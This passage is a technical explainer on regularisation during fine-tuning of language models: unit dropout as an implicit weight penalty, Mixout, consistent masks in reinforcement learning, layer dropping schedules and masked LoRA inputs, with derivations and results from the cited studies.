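The probability-weighted average of the errors is 0.22. At $p = 0.5$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1, so the penalty would be 2, nine times as large.

### A pull towards zero

The penalty's gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $\frac{2p}{1-p}h_i^2 w_i$. It has the same sign as the weight, so gradient descent moves the weight towards zero, more strongly where the activation is large. In the example, the gradients are 0.44 for the first weight and 0.22 for the second, although the first weight is smaller.

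Now suppose that $(0.5, 1)$ are pretrained weights and that the new task needs no change, because the correct answer is still 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would leave the weights unchanged. With masking at $p = 0.1$, the expected loss is lowest at about $(0.47, 0.95)$. The weights shrink by 5%, and the full network's prediction falls from the correct value of 2 to 1.89.

The weights can change more if the pretrained model's prediction depends on a single unit. The weights $(1, 0)$ also predict 2, but their penalty is 0.44, twice as high. Masked fine-tuning would move them to the same $(0.47, 0.95)$, which spreads the prediction over both units but may disrupt whatever the second unit did before. The toy model exaggerates this effect because it has only one training example. In a real run, varied data limit how far the weights can move without raising the ordinary loss.

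With many examples, the penalty on $w_i$ is proportional to the sum of $h_i^2$ over the data. Srivastava and colleagues derive this form and identify it as ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, with a separate penalty strength for each input. Weight decay instead shrinks every weight at the same rate, whatever the data contain. If a unit is inactive on the fine-tuning text, masking puts no penalty on its output weights. Masking may therefore be less disruptive than strong weight decay to abilities that depend on such units. However, it still penalises the output weights of units that are active on the new text, and some of those weights also serve older abilities.

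### Beyond squared error

Language models predict probabilities, which changes the form of the penalty. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked it out for logistic regression, which predicts the probability $q$ that an example belongs to one of two classes. To second order, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{n,i} q_n(1-q_n)\,h_{ni}^2\,w_i^2$$

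where $n$ runs over examples. The new factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so confident predictions incur little penalty. Wager and colleagues conclude that dropout favours features that are rare but decisive. In a simulation, they hid the signal in 50 features that were each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. On test examples where a useful feature was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and an ordinary penalty on squared weights reached 66%.

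For a deep network there is no exact formula, but a second-order expansion in the activations of one masked layer gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\tilde h)] \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j^2}$$

For squared error the second derivative is $2w_j^2$, which gives the exact result above. In general, training can reduce the extra term by shrinking weights, making units less active, or moving to a region where the loss curves less. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning*, argue that this pressure makes units either clearly active or clearly inactive. The pull towards zero is exact only for the linear output, but the general formula does not penalise distance from the pretrained weights either.

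Both derivations use only the mean and variance of the noise, so the noise should not have to set units to zero. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by multiplying activations by Gaussian random numbers with the same mean and variance as the scaled masks. Test error with Gaussian noise was 0.95% on MNIST and 12.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.08% and 12.6% with ordinary dropout.

### Mixout: masking towards the pretrained weights

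If ordinary masking pulls towards zero, a small change to the procedure can make it pull towards the pretrained weights instead. Mixout, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, picks units at random as dropout does. It then replaces their outgoing weights with the pretrained values, where dropout would in effect set them to zero. With $u$ for the pretrained weights and $w$ for the current ones, the weights used at a training step are

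$$\Phi = u + \frac{M(w-u)}{1-p}$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, with one random draw for each unit. This is a rearranged form of their definition, and it shows that Mixout is dropout with inverse scaling applied to the change since pretraining. Setting $u = 0$ gives ordinary dropout. At the first step $w = u$, so $\Phi = u$ whatever the mask, and the model starts exactly as pretraining left it.

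To derive the penalty, Lee and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount $c > 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) \ge \mathcal{L}(w) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\cdot(\Phi - w) + \frac{c}{2}\|\Phi - w\|^2$$

Averaging over masks removes the middle term, because $\Phi$ averages to $w$. The squared distance averages to $\frac{p}{1-p}\|w-u\|^2$, by the same variance calculation as before. The result is

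$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\Phi)] \ge \mathcal{L}(w) + \frac{c\,p}{2(1-p)}\|w-u\|^2$$

The penalty now applies to the distance from the pretrained weights. In the two-unit example it becomes $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\big((w_i-u_i)h_i\big)^2$, which is zero at $(0.5, 1)$, so a model that already gives the right answer stays where it is. The general proof only gives a lower bound on the expected loss, and minimising that bound need not minimise the loss itself. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks.

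Lee and colleagues checked the prediction on a small network trained on EMNIST Digits, a large set of handwritten digits, and then fine-tuned on MNIST. As $p$ rose, the fine-tuned weights ended up further from the pretrained ones with dropout and closer to them with Mixout. Accuracy on EMNIST fell from 99.2% to about 72% with Mixout at every value of $p$. With dropout it fell 4.1, 7.4 and 10.5 points further than with Mixout, at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. More dropout meant more forgetting here, as the derivation would suggest. However, raising $p$ in Mixout kept the weights closer to their starting point without preserving more of the old accuracy, so distance in weight space is a poor substitute for testing the old task.

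The main experiments were on BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that was notoriously unstable when fine-tuned on small datasets. Lee and colleagues trained it for three passes on four language tasks with 2,500 to 8,500 examples each, repeating every setting 20 times:

| Average score over 20 runs | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout 0.1 and ordinary weight decay | 56.5 | 83.4 | 38.8 | 82.4 |
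| Weight decay towards pretrained weights (0.01) | 56.3 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 85.4 |
| Mixout 0.8 | 64.0 | 89.0 | 57.9 | 89.4 |

Most of the gain came from avoiding failed runs. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, seven of the 20 runs with dropout did no better than chance, compared with one run with Mixout at a probability of 0.7. The best runs scored 63.3 with dropout and 63.8 with Mixout. On SST-2, a sentiment task with 67,000 examples, the average scores were 93.4 with dropout and 93.5 with Mixout plus weight decay towards the pretrained weights.

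Mixout took about a third longer to train than dropout, and it needs a second copy of the pretrained weights, about 8 gigabytes for a four-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Its BERT results date from a time when fine-tuning often failed outright. They show that the reference point of the noise matters for stability, but they measure only the new tasks, so they do not show that BERT kept more of its earlier abilities.

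### Masked in training, unmasked in use

Srivastava and colleagues tested how well the full network approximates the average of the masked ones by comparing it on MNIST with an average over random masks. The average needed about 50 masks to match the full network, and with more masks it was better by less than one standard deviation.

The approximation can fail badly when masks remove too much. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia text with random attention masks. Each token could attend to only 64 of 512 positions, and the selection changed on every forward pass. When the masks were removed after training, the model had a perplexity of 78.2, compared with 37.3 for a model trained normally. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.) With a fixed random mask applied, its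 perplexity rose to 104.4.

The normally trained model's attention pattern shows why this was so damaging. That model put about 91% of its attention on the 64 most important positions for each token, and a random selection of 64 would usually miss most of these. The model trained with random masks developed flatter attention, which Aquino-Michaels interprets as an adaptation to the noise, and it did not recover when the masks were removed. The experiment removed 87.5% of the connections and trained from scratch, so its results do not predict the effect of masking 10% of feed-forward units in a pretrained model. They do show that drawing a new random mask at every step does not guarantee that the full network will perform well. Aquino-Michaels did not test gradually reducing the masking or mixing masked with unmasked passes.

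One check that takes little compute is to evaluate the full network during fine-tuning, with masks off, on both the new task and some earlier ones. If the masked training loss keeps falling while the full network's loss stalls, the weights are adapting to the masks without improving the full network, which is the one people will use.

### Mismatched masks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a mismatch within training itself. In policy-gradient methods, the model first generates a response, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and a later update makes well-rewarded responses more probable. PPO, a common method of this kind, limits each update by monitoring the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response $a$ to an input $s$. If the model uses mask $m$ when it generates and a fresh mask $m'$ when it updates, the ratio is

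$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m')}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s, m)}$$

This differs from 1 even before any weight has changed. The update treats a difference between two masks as a difference between two policies.

Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage on simulated robots and Atari games. Their remedy is to save the mask from the generation step and apply it again in the update. This gives an unbiased gradient because the mask can count as part of the action. The joint log probability is $\log p(m) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$, and the first term does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they compared fresh and saved masks using PPO and A2C, an older method without PPO's limit on the ratio. Scores are relative to training without dropout:

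| Drop rate | A2C, fresh masks | A2C, saved masks | PPO, fresh masks | PPO, saved masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 77% | 61% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 72% | 21% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 49% | 7% | 55% |

Transformers were more sensitive to mask changes than simpler networks. In an untrained four-layer GPT, changing the mask at a drop rate of 0.1 moved the preferred action about as much as changing it at 0.75 did in a plain three-layer network. With fresh masks, GPT models trained with PPO did no better than random play on HalfCheetah at any drop rate, but with saved masks they trained stably. Across the robot tasks, however, models trained without dropout did slightly better on average than those trained with saved masks.

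Jung uses saved masks for a different purpose, to add variety. GRPO, a popular method for training language models on mathematics, samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer by how far it scores above the group's average. If all the answers are identical, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens with COCONUT, in which the model reasons by feeding its hidden vectors back into itself instead of writing out the steps. It doesn't choose words at random while reasoning, so every attempt at a question follows the same path.

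Dropout-GRPO gives each attempt its own mask, so each one runs on a slightly different sub-network. The mask stays fixed through all six reasoning steps, and the update recreates it from a stored random seed, which takes up a few bytes, far less than the masks themselves. With the old weights, the replayed pass reproduces the original exactly and the ratio is 1, but only on the same hardware and software version.

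Jung tested GRPO with dropout on a COCONUT version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a drop rate of 0.1 and 32 attempts per question. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.3% to 29.0%, while GRPO without dropout left accuracy unchanged. The gain is small, and the original Qwen model scored 62.5% before it was converted to COCONUT. The training questions included GSM8K-hard, which repeats GSM8K test questions with larger numbers, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the questions. But accuracy also rose by three points on MultiArith, an arithmetic test that was not in the training data.

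Even when masks are replayed, Dropout-GRPO optimises the average reward of the masked sub-networks, while the deployed model runs without masks. Jung lists this mismatch as a limitation. Language models that write out their reasoning already get varied answers from randomly sampling words, so they do not need masks to produce variety. For these models, the simplest way to avoid mismatched masks in reinforcement learning is to set the drop rate to zero, even if the earlier supervised fine-tuning used dropout.

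## Dropping whole layers: the procedure, scaling and schedule

Layer dropping randomly zeroes or rescales everything a layer adds to the hidden vectors, as unit masking does for individual units. Each random draw can cover a whole layer or half of one, and a whole batch or a single sequence. The drop rate can also vary with depth and over the training run. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from pretraining, and some of it does not carry over to a model that is already trained.

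### The layer update

Let $H_\ell$ hold the hidden vectors that enter layer $\ell$, and let $f_\ell(H_\ell)$ be everything the layer would add to them. With inverse scaling, the training update is

$$H_{\ell+1} = H_\ell + \frac{M_\ell\, f_\ell(H_\ell)}{1-p_\ell}$$

where $M_\ell$ is 0 with probability $p_\ell$ and 1 otherwise. Outside training, every layer runs and there is no division. An efficient version, like the one in PyTorch's *LayerDropout*, handles each layer in four steps:

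1. Draw a zero or a one for each sequence in the batch.
2. Set aside the sequences that drew a zero.
3. Run the layer on the rest (and, for inverse scaling, divide what it adds by $1-p_\ell$).
4. Join the two groups again.

Sequences that skip the layer need no forward or backward computation in it, so layer dropping saves a fraction $p_\ell$ of the layer's computation. Unit masking saves almost none, because the hardware still multiplies the full matrices.

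Each entry $f_j$ of the layer's correction has the same mean and variance as it would under unit masking at the same rate. The difference is that all the entries now disappear together. For a linear output with weights $w_j$ and squared error, the penalties are

$$\text{units: } \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (w_j f_j)^2 \qquad\quad \text{layer: } \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\sum_j w_j f_j\Big)^2$$

If each of 2,560 entries contributes 1/2,560 to the prediction, their total contribution is 1. At $p = 0.1$ the layer penalty is then 0.11, 2,560 times the unit penalty. The ratio is smaller when the entries partly cancel, but this difference is why dropping layers disturbs a network so much more than masking units at the same rate. Unit masking favours predictions spread over many units, whereas layer dropping favours a small total contribution from each layer. Neither penalty refers to the pretrained weights.

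Lee, Kang and Watanabe (2021), in *Layer Pruning on Demand with Intermediate CTC*, found a related effect in a 24-layer speech recogniser. Training with layer dropping made the outputs of neighbouring layers in the second half of the network much more alike. They explain that a layer has to work in much the same way whether or not the previous layer ran. A pretrained model whose layers perform distinct functions would have to change to reach that state.

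### Three scaling conventions

Published code differs on where to rescale, and papers often leave the choice unstated. With a drop rate of 0.2, the possibilities are:

| Convention | Layer's output in training | Layer's output in use |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse scaling | × 1.25 | × 1 |
| Scaling afterwards | × 1 | × 0.8 |
| No scaling | × 1 | × 1 |

In the original version, Huang and colleagues scaled the layers' outputs after training, as does MosaicML's *Stochastic Depth (Block)*, a module for image networks. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.layer_drop* has no scaling, and Elhoushi and colleagues report that torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, has none either. *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition* (2021) uses inverse scaling, which keeps the expected output equal to the full layer's.

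As with unit masking, inverse scaling is the natural choice for a pretrained model. Scaling afterwards would cut every layer's contribution to 80% before fine-tuning had changed any weights. Without scaling, the weights may grow to make up for the missing layers.

Inverse scaling also makes tuning easier. Elhoushi and colleagues found that the size of the activations in a 40-layer model after ten training steps depended on the drop rate without scaling, but stayed roughly constant across drop rates with inverse scaling. With inverse scaling, the best learning rate, weight decay and batch size for a 271-million-parameter model were nearly the same at most drop rates, though the best learning rate and weight decay were lower at very high rates. They mostly tested drop rates that stayed constant during training, and always trained from random weights.

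### A 32-layer example

Take a model with 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, whose drop rate rises evenly from 0 at the first layer to 0.2 at the last:

$$p_\ell = 0.2 \times \frac{\ell}{31}$$

The average rate is 0.1, so an average pass runs $32 \times 0.9 = 28.8$ layers. The first 16 layers lose 0.8 of a layer per pass on average, and the last 16 lose 2.4. All 32 run with probability

$$\prod_{\ell=0}^{31}(1-p_\ell) \approx 0.032$$

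A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with 16 sequences each makes 16,000 passes, and only about 500 of them run every layer, as the finished model will. Most of the others come close. The number of layers run has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so roughly three quarters of passes run between 27 and 30 layers. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021) proves more generally that the sampled depth stays near its average with high probability. It also notes that there are no principled guidelines for choosing the rates.

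### LayerDrop and Progressive Layer Dropping

Huang and colleagues gave later layers higher drop rates because they expected early layers to extract basic features that the later ones rely on. The rates rose linearly with depth, reaching 0.5 at the last layer. When they raised the last layer's rate to 0.8, the network matched the error of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 in 40% less time.

Two papers brought the method to transformers. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced LayerDrop to train one model that people could later shorten to any depth. During training, they dropped each layer with the same probability, usually 0.2. After training, they removed every other layer. A language model trained without LayerDrop performed badly after this pruning, while one trained with it outperformed smaller models trained from scratch.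 Removing the first or last half of the layers was particularly harmful.

LayerDrop also acted as a regulariser. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it lowered the perplexity of a full 16-layer model from 18.7 to 18.3. Fan and colleagues also used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. In eight comparisons on language-understanding tasks, the 24-layer model scored higher with LayerDrop than without it in five, the same in two and lower in one, and no difference exceeded 0.4 points. This is one of the few cases of layer dropping in fine-tuning, but the comparison changes both stages at once, so it does not isolate the effect of using LayerDrop in fine-tuning. The model had also learned to work with missing layers before fine-tuning began, unlike most current models.

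In *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, Zhang and He (2020) dropped layers to speed up BERT's pretraining. They used inverse scaling and raised the drop rate both with depth and over time, up to 0.5 at the last of 12 layers. Training took 24% less time for the same number of examples. After fine-tuning at full depth, the model scored 83.2 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.1 for ordinary BERT.

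About half of that gain came from moving the normalisation step and raising the learning rate, not from dropping layers. BERT originally normalised the hidden vectors after each residual addition (post-norm). Zhang and He moved this step to the input of each block (pre-norm), which leaves the residual connection untouched. This move and the higher learning rate alone brought the score to 82.6. Random dropping at a fixed rate added only 0.1, and a rate that rose over time but not with depth did no better. The rest of the gain came from dropping later layers more often.

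Pre-norm models also tolerate layer dropping better. When Zhang and He dropped half the layers at random, the post-norm model became much worse, and at a higher learning rate its training diverged. The pre-norm model's final loss was only slightly higher. Most current language models use some form of pre-norm, so they are better suited to layer dropping than the original BERT was.

### The 2026 pretraining study

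Elhoushi and colleagues, from the chip company Cerebras and the university MBZUAI, conducted the most thorough study of layer dropping in language models. They did more than 2,400 pretraining runs on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, or about 18 billion tokens for the 906-million-parameter model. Since almost no text repeats at this scale, any benefit had to come from something other than reduced overfitting.

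They first compared dropping whole layers with dropping the attention and feed-forward blocks independently. At a rate of 0.1, the validation loss of the 271-million-parameter model was 2.367 with whole layers and 2.377 with separate blocks. For a 503-million-parameter model, the losses were 2.170 and 2.174. Dropping whole layers gave the lower loss both times, but another of their comparisons reports 2.331 for the smaller model with whole layers at the same rate. That differs from the first result by 0.036, while the two methods differed by only 0.010 on that model. Fan and colleagues had also found no large difference between the methods. Dropping whole layers is simpler to implement, which is reason enough to prefer it.

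At every rate tested, drawing the layers to skip separately for each sequence gave a lower loss than making one draw for the whole batch. However, a single draw means the hardware need not load a skipped layer's weights. As a compromise, each processor can make its own draw, as in MosaicML's module, or each small batch can have a new draw when several contribute to a single update.

#### Rates over depth

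Elhoushi and colleagues compared three ways of distributing a given amount of dropping over the layers. The rate can be the same everywhere, switch between zero and a fixed value from one layer to the next, or increase steadily from zero. They trace the alternating pattern to LayerDrop, although Fan and colleagues used every other layer only as a rule for shortening the finished model. The losses below are for the full model on validation data:

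| Compute saved | Drop rates over depth | 271M | 503M | 906M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 2.294 | 2.110 | 1.953 |
| 10% | 0.1 everywhere | 2.331 | 2.141 | 1.977 |
| 10% | Alternating 0 and 0.2 | 2.323 | 2.143 | 1.979 |
| 10% | Increasing from 0 to 0.2 | 2.328 | 2.132 | 1.972 |
| 20% | 0.2 everywhere | 2.369 | 2.174 | 2.008 |
| 20% | Alternating 0 and 0.4 | 2.357 | 2.169 | 2.004 |
| 20% | Increasing from 0 to 0.4 | 2.363 | 2.162 | 1.998 |

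All of these settings raised the loss. Increasing rates raised it least in the two larger models, but the differences between patterns were much smaller than the increase from dropping twice as much.

#### Rates over time

The schedule over time mattered more. In the next comparison, the rates always increase with depth, and the value shown is the last layer's peak rate. A falling schedule starts at that value and declines to zero by the end of training, while a rising schedule starts at zero and ends at that value.

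| Compute saved | Highest rate and schedule | 271M | 503M | 906M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 2.294 | 2.110 | 1.953 |
| 5% | 0.1, constant | 2.310 | 2.121 | 1.961 |
| 5% | 0.2, rising | 2.325 | 2.139 | 1.979 |
| 5% | 0.2, falling | 2.304 | 2.110 | 1.951 |
| 10% | 0.2, constant | 2.328 | 2.132 | 1.972 |
| 10% | 0.4, rising | 2.357 | 2.172 | 2.014 |
| 10% | 0.4, falling | 2.312 | 2.116 | 1.955 |
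| 20% | 0.4, constant | 2.363 | 2.162 | 1.998 |
| 20% | 0.8, rising | 2.442 | 2.257 | 2.090 |
| 20% | 0.8, falling | 2.361 | 2.147 | 1.983 |

Falling rates did best in all nine comparisons and rising rates did worst. Layer dropping also beat ordinary training for the 906-million-parameter model, which reached a loss of 1.951 instead of 1.953 with 5% less computation. The 0.002 difference may be chance, since the results include no measure of variation across repeated runs. The 503-million-parameter model's loss was 0.03% above its baseline, although Elhoushi and colleagues say that it beat the baseline. There is stronger evidence that a falling schedule saves 5 to 10% of the computation with almost no increase in loss.

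They suggest that strong noise at the start may move the weights through a wider range of values before they settle, and that a network whose effective depth grows may be easier to train. Neither reason fits fine-tuning well, because the weights already start in a good place and a falling drop rate would disturb the network most while it is closest to its pretrained state. The one clear advantage of a falling rate in fine-tuning is that the last updates train the full network.

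The result also conflicts less with Zhang and He's rising drop rates than it seems to, because 95% of the rise happens in the first 3% of training. Their schedule is therefore closer to a constant rate with a short warm-up, and without the warm-up their training failed at 16-bit precision. Elhoushi and colleagues raise the rate throughout the run, so they drop the most layers at the end of training.

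### Schedules for fine-tuning

Elhoushi and colleagues leave supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining to future work. They cite *STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that rising rates suit fine-tuning. Hillier and colleagues favoured a rising rate for small datasets, but they tested unit masking and trained every model from scratch.

Their models had about 50 million parameters, and the masks covered the outputs of the embedding and attention blocks at rates of up to 0.1. On Simple English Wikipedia, which is small enough for the models to overfit, perplexity was 2.26 without dropout and 1.88 with a constant rate. It was 1.87 when the rate rose over 5,000 of the 30,000 steps, and 1.88 when it rose over all of them. Dropout clearly helped, but the schedule made almost no difference. On OpenWebText, which is larger, perplexity was 2.26 with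 a rate that fell to zero over the first 5,000 steps, compared with 2.29 without dropout and 2.34 with a constant rate. These results are evidence about overfitting in small models, but only weak evidence about fine-tuning or layer dropping.

The most direct advice comes from *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which found that a constant drop rate worked best when training started from a pretrained model.

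The effect of a drop-rate schedule also depends on the learning rate. Fine-tuning usually lowers the learning rate over the run, so the weights move most in the early steps. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero, and the drop rate either rises linearly from 0 to $p$ or falls linearly from $p$ to 0. Both schedules have an average drop rate of $p/2$ over the steps, but when the steps are weighted by the learning rate, the falling schedule averages $2p/3$ and the rising one $p/3$. Because of this twofold difference, fine-tuning comparisons of the two schedules should adjust the maximum rates or test several of them.

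### Running a model with layers missing

Training with layer dropping had a much larger effect on shortened models than on full ones. Elhoushi and colleagues tested two ways of shortening a model without any further training. In early exit, the model stops after some layer and predicts the next token from the hidden vector at that point. In layer skipping, it leaves out layers in the middle. The largest runs used falling schedules with very high starting rates:

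| Model and highest rate | Compute saved | Full model's loss | Loss without every other layer | Loss after 75% of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, no dropping | 0% | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8B, 0.6 | 15% | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9B, no dropping | 0% | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
| 3.9B, 0.8 | 20% | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |
| 8.2B, 0.99 | 25% | 1.663 | 1.991 | 1.777 |

Removing every other layer from the 3.9-billion-parameter model pretrained without layer dropping cut the typical probability of the correct token from 0.18 to 0.002. With layer dropping in pretraining, the probability fell only from 0.17 to 0.12. Alternating drop rates gave the best results for skipping middle layers but didn't help with early exit, probably because training never dropped several layers in a row. Increasing and uniform rates did help with early exit.

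The full models show a less consistent benefit. At 1.8 billion parameters, layer dropping lowered the validation loss, but the ordinary model scored higher on nine of eleven benchmarks and tied on the other two. At 3.9 billion, the model trained with layer dropping had a slightly higher loss but scored better on seven benchmarks and worse on four. An earlier abstract by Elhoushi and colleagues claimed that layer dropping lowered the loss at that size, but the later figures contradict this. The 8.2-billion-parameter model has no counterpart trained without dropping. Smaller models with falling schedules stayed within about 0.5% of the ordinary models' loss when trained on more text per parameter.

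A model that tolerates missing layers can generate text faster. In self-speculative decoding, a subset of the layers drafts several tokens and the full model then checks them together, so the output is the same as the full model would produce alone. The speed-up was 1.54 times for the 3.9-billion-parameter model trained with layer dropping and 1.02 times for the one trained without it. Dropping layers during pretraining also helped when Elhoushi and colleagues froze the finished models and trained small extra layers at the exit points.

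Models trained with a falling schedule, in which the dropping fades out by the end of training, could still exit early about as well as those trained with constant rates. The tolerance for missing layers that dropping had produced early in training therefore survived many later updates. This does not show that knowledge would survive a change of task, because tolerance for missing layers is a different property and the training text stayed the same throughout.

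### Skipping is not freezing

It is tempting to think that layer dropping protects a pretrained model because a skipped layer's weights get no gradient. To see how much protection this gives, consider one layer with weights $\theta$ and input $x$, and write $b$ for its random draw:

$$x' = x + \frac{b}{1-p}\,f(x;\theta)$$

Let $g(x')$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the weight gradient is $\frac{b}{1-p}J^\top g(x')$. It is zero with probability $p$. With probability $1-p$ it is larger than usual by the factor $1/(1-p)$, so its average is

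$$(1-p)\times\frac{1}{1-p}\,J^\top g\Big(x+\frac{f}{1-p}\Big) = J^\top g\Big(x+\frac{f}{1-p}\Big)$$

The factors $1-p$ and $1/(1-p)$ cancel, so the layer's average gradient differs from the full network's gradient, $J^\top g(x+f)$, only in the point at which $g$ is evaluated. If the layer's correction is small enough that $g$ hardly changes between the two points, the average gradient is nearly the same as without dropping. For example, a layer with a drop rate of 0.2 gets a gradient 1.25 times as large in the 80% of passes that include it. Dropping other layers also changes $x$ and $g$, but it does not reintroduce a factor of $1-p$.

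Without inverse scaling, the average gradient would shrink to about $1-p$ of its usual size, but this would offer little protection with AdamW. AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by its running root mean square, so a constant factor in the gradient cancels out. If the whole batch shares one draw, the average step is about $\sqrt{1-p}$ of its normal size with or without inverse scaling. At a drop rate of 0.2, the average step is still 89% of its normal size.

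As with masked units, AdamW's running average of gradients and its weight decay can still move the weights of a skipped layer. With the usual settings, the running average keeps 90% of its value after a step with zero gradient, so the layer moves about 90% as far as it did the step before. If the layer stayed skipped, it would still drift by the equivalent of about nine ordinary steps. Whether a skipped layer moves depends on the software. PyTorch's optimisers update a weight whose recorded gradient is zero but ignore one with no recorded gradient.

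With separate draws for each sequence, every layer gets a gradient at practically every step, because the chance that all 16 sequences in a batch skip a given layer at a rate of 0.2 is less than one in a hundred billion. Even if a skipped layer's weights did stay fixed, its neighbours would still adapt to its absence, so the same weights would receive different inputs and could have a different effect on the output. Someone who wants a layer to stay as pretraining left it should freeze it, and preferably also the layers that feed into it.

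### How many layers a pretrained model can lose

The models in the 2026 study were trained from the start to work with missing layers. Fine-tuning with layer dropping depends on how well an ordinary pretrained model works when some of its layers are suddenly missing. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by permanently removing layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each number of layers $n$, they looked for the block of $n$ consecutive layers whose removal should do the least damage.

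Their reasoning starts from the residual connection. Unrolling the layer updates gives the final hidden vector as a sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

If a layer's output is small compared with the hidden vector it is added to, removing the layer changes that vector only slightly. But the change also alters the input to every later layer, so removing an early layer affects more layers than removing a late one. Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the hidden vector entering a block of layers and the one leaving it, and removed the block with the smallest angle, which was usually in the deeper part of the network.

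After removal, they repaired the models with a small amount of QLoRA training on general web text. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly level up to a certain point and then dropped abruptly to chance:

| Model family | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 25% |
| Qwen, first generation (7 and 14 billion) | 20% |

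Much of the tolerance did not depend on the repair, which improved these results only modestly. Other measures showed more damage than MMLU did. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on GSM8K (mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense questions) fell as soon as any layers were removed. Next-token loss also rose steadily with the number of layers removed, even after the repair. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge, while deeper ones matter more for reasoning.

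Dropping 10% of the layers on average is well below all the thresholds in the table, so a pretrained model would plausibly keep working through the first steps of fine-tuning. The comparison is inexact, because Gromov and colleagues chose the least harmful block and removed it once, whereas layer dropping picks new layers at random on every pass. When they removed the deepest layers except the last, without choosing by angle, the models did poorly until repaired. In fine-tuning, the repair would have to come from the new task's data, which may contain little that uses the older abilities.

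Their results also point to a problem with the usual rule of increasing the drop rate with depth. Deeper layers are generally easier to remove, which supports the rule, but the final layer is an exception, and the rule gives it the highest drop rate. Blocks that include the final layer change the hidden vector more than almost any others, and Gromov and colleagues conclude that one should never remove it. Fan and colleagues also found the first and last layers to be the most important. A network trained with increasing rates from the start can adapt, but a pretrained one has come to rely on its last layer in every pass.

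For fine-tuning, it therefore makes sense to increase the rate with depth but set it to zero for the last layer. The torchtune setup function described in PyTorch's *torchtune.modules.prepare layer dropout* uses the same rate for every layer by default, but users can choose how the rate scales with depth and which layers to include.

One can then narrow down the maximum rate before training by measuring how much dropping layers raises the pretrained model's loss. With the weights fixed and dropping switched on, one can compute the loss on ordinary text and on a few reasoning problems at maximum rates of, say, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, averaging over many random draws. If the loss rises sharply at a given rate, the early updates at that rate will mostly repair the network instead of teaching it the task. If the loss rises only slightly, fine-tuning can start from a network that still works, although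 this does not guarantee that old abilities will survive.

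## Applying the randomness only to the update

Fine-tuning with unit masking or layer dropping partly trains the pretrained weights to work with units or layers missing. With an adapter, the random dropping can apply to the added weights alone, so the pretrained network always runs in full. Other methods run the whole network in the forward pass and randomise only which weights they update.

### Masking the input of a LoRA branch

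The dropout setting in adapter libraries usually masks the input of the LoRA branch and leaves the pretrained path alone. For an input vector $x$, the layer computes

$$\tilde y = W_0 x + BA\,\frac{m\odot x}{1-p}$$

where $B$ includes LoRA's constant scaling factor. The average over masks is $(W_0+BA)x$, the output of the finished layer. Only the second term is random. Write $c_i$ for column $i$ of $BA$, which is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights on input $i$. If the layer's output has a target $t$ and the loss is the squared error, the variance argument used for ordinary masking gives

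$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t-\tilde y\|^2 = \|t-(W_0+BA)x\|^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i x_i^2\,\|c_i\|^2$$

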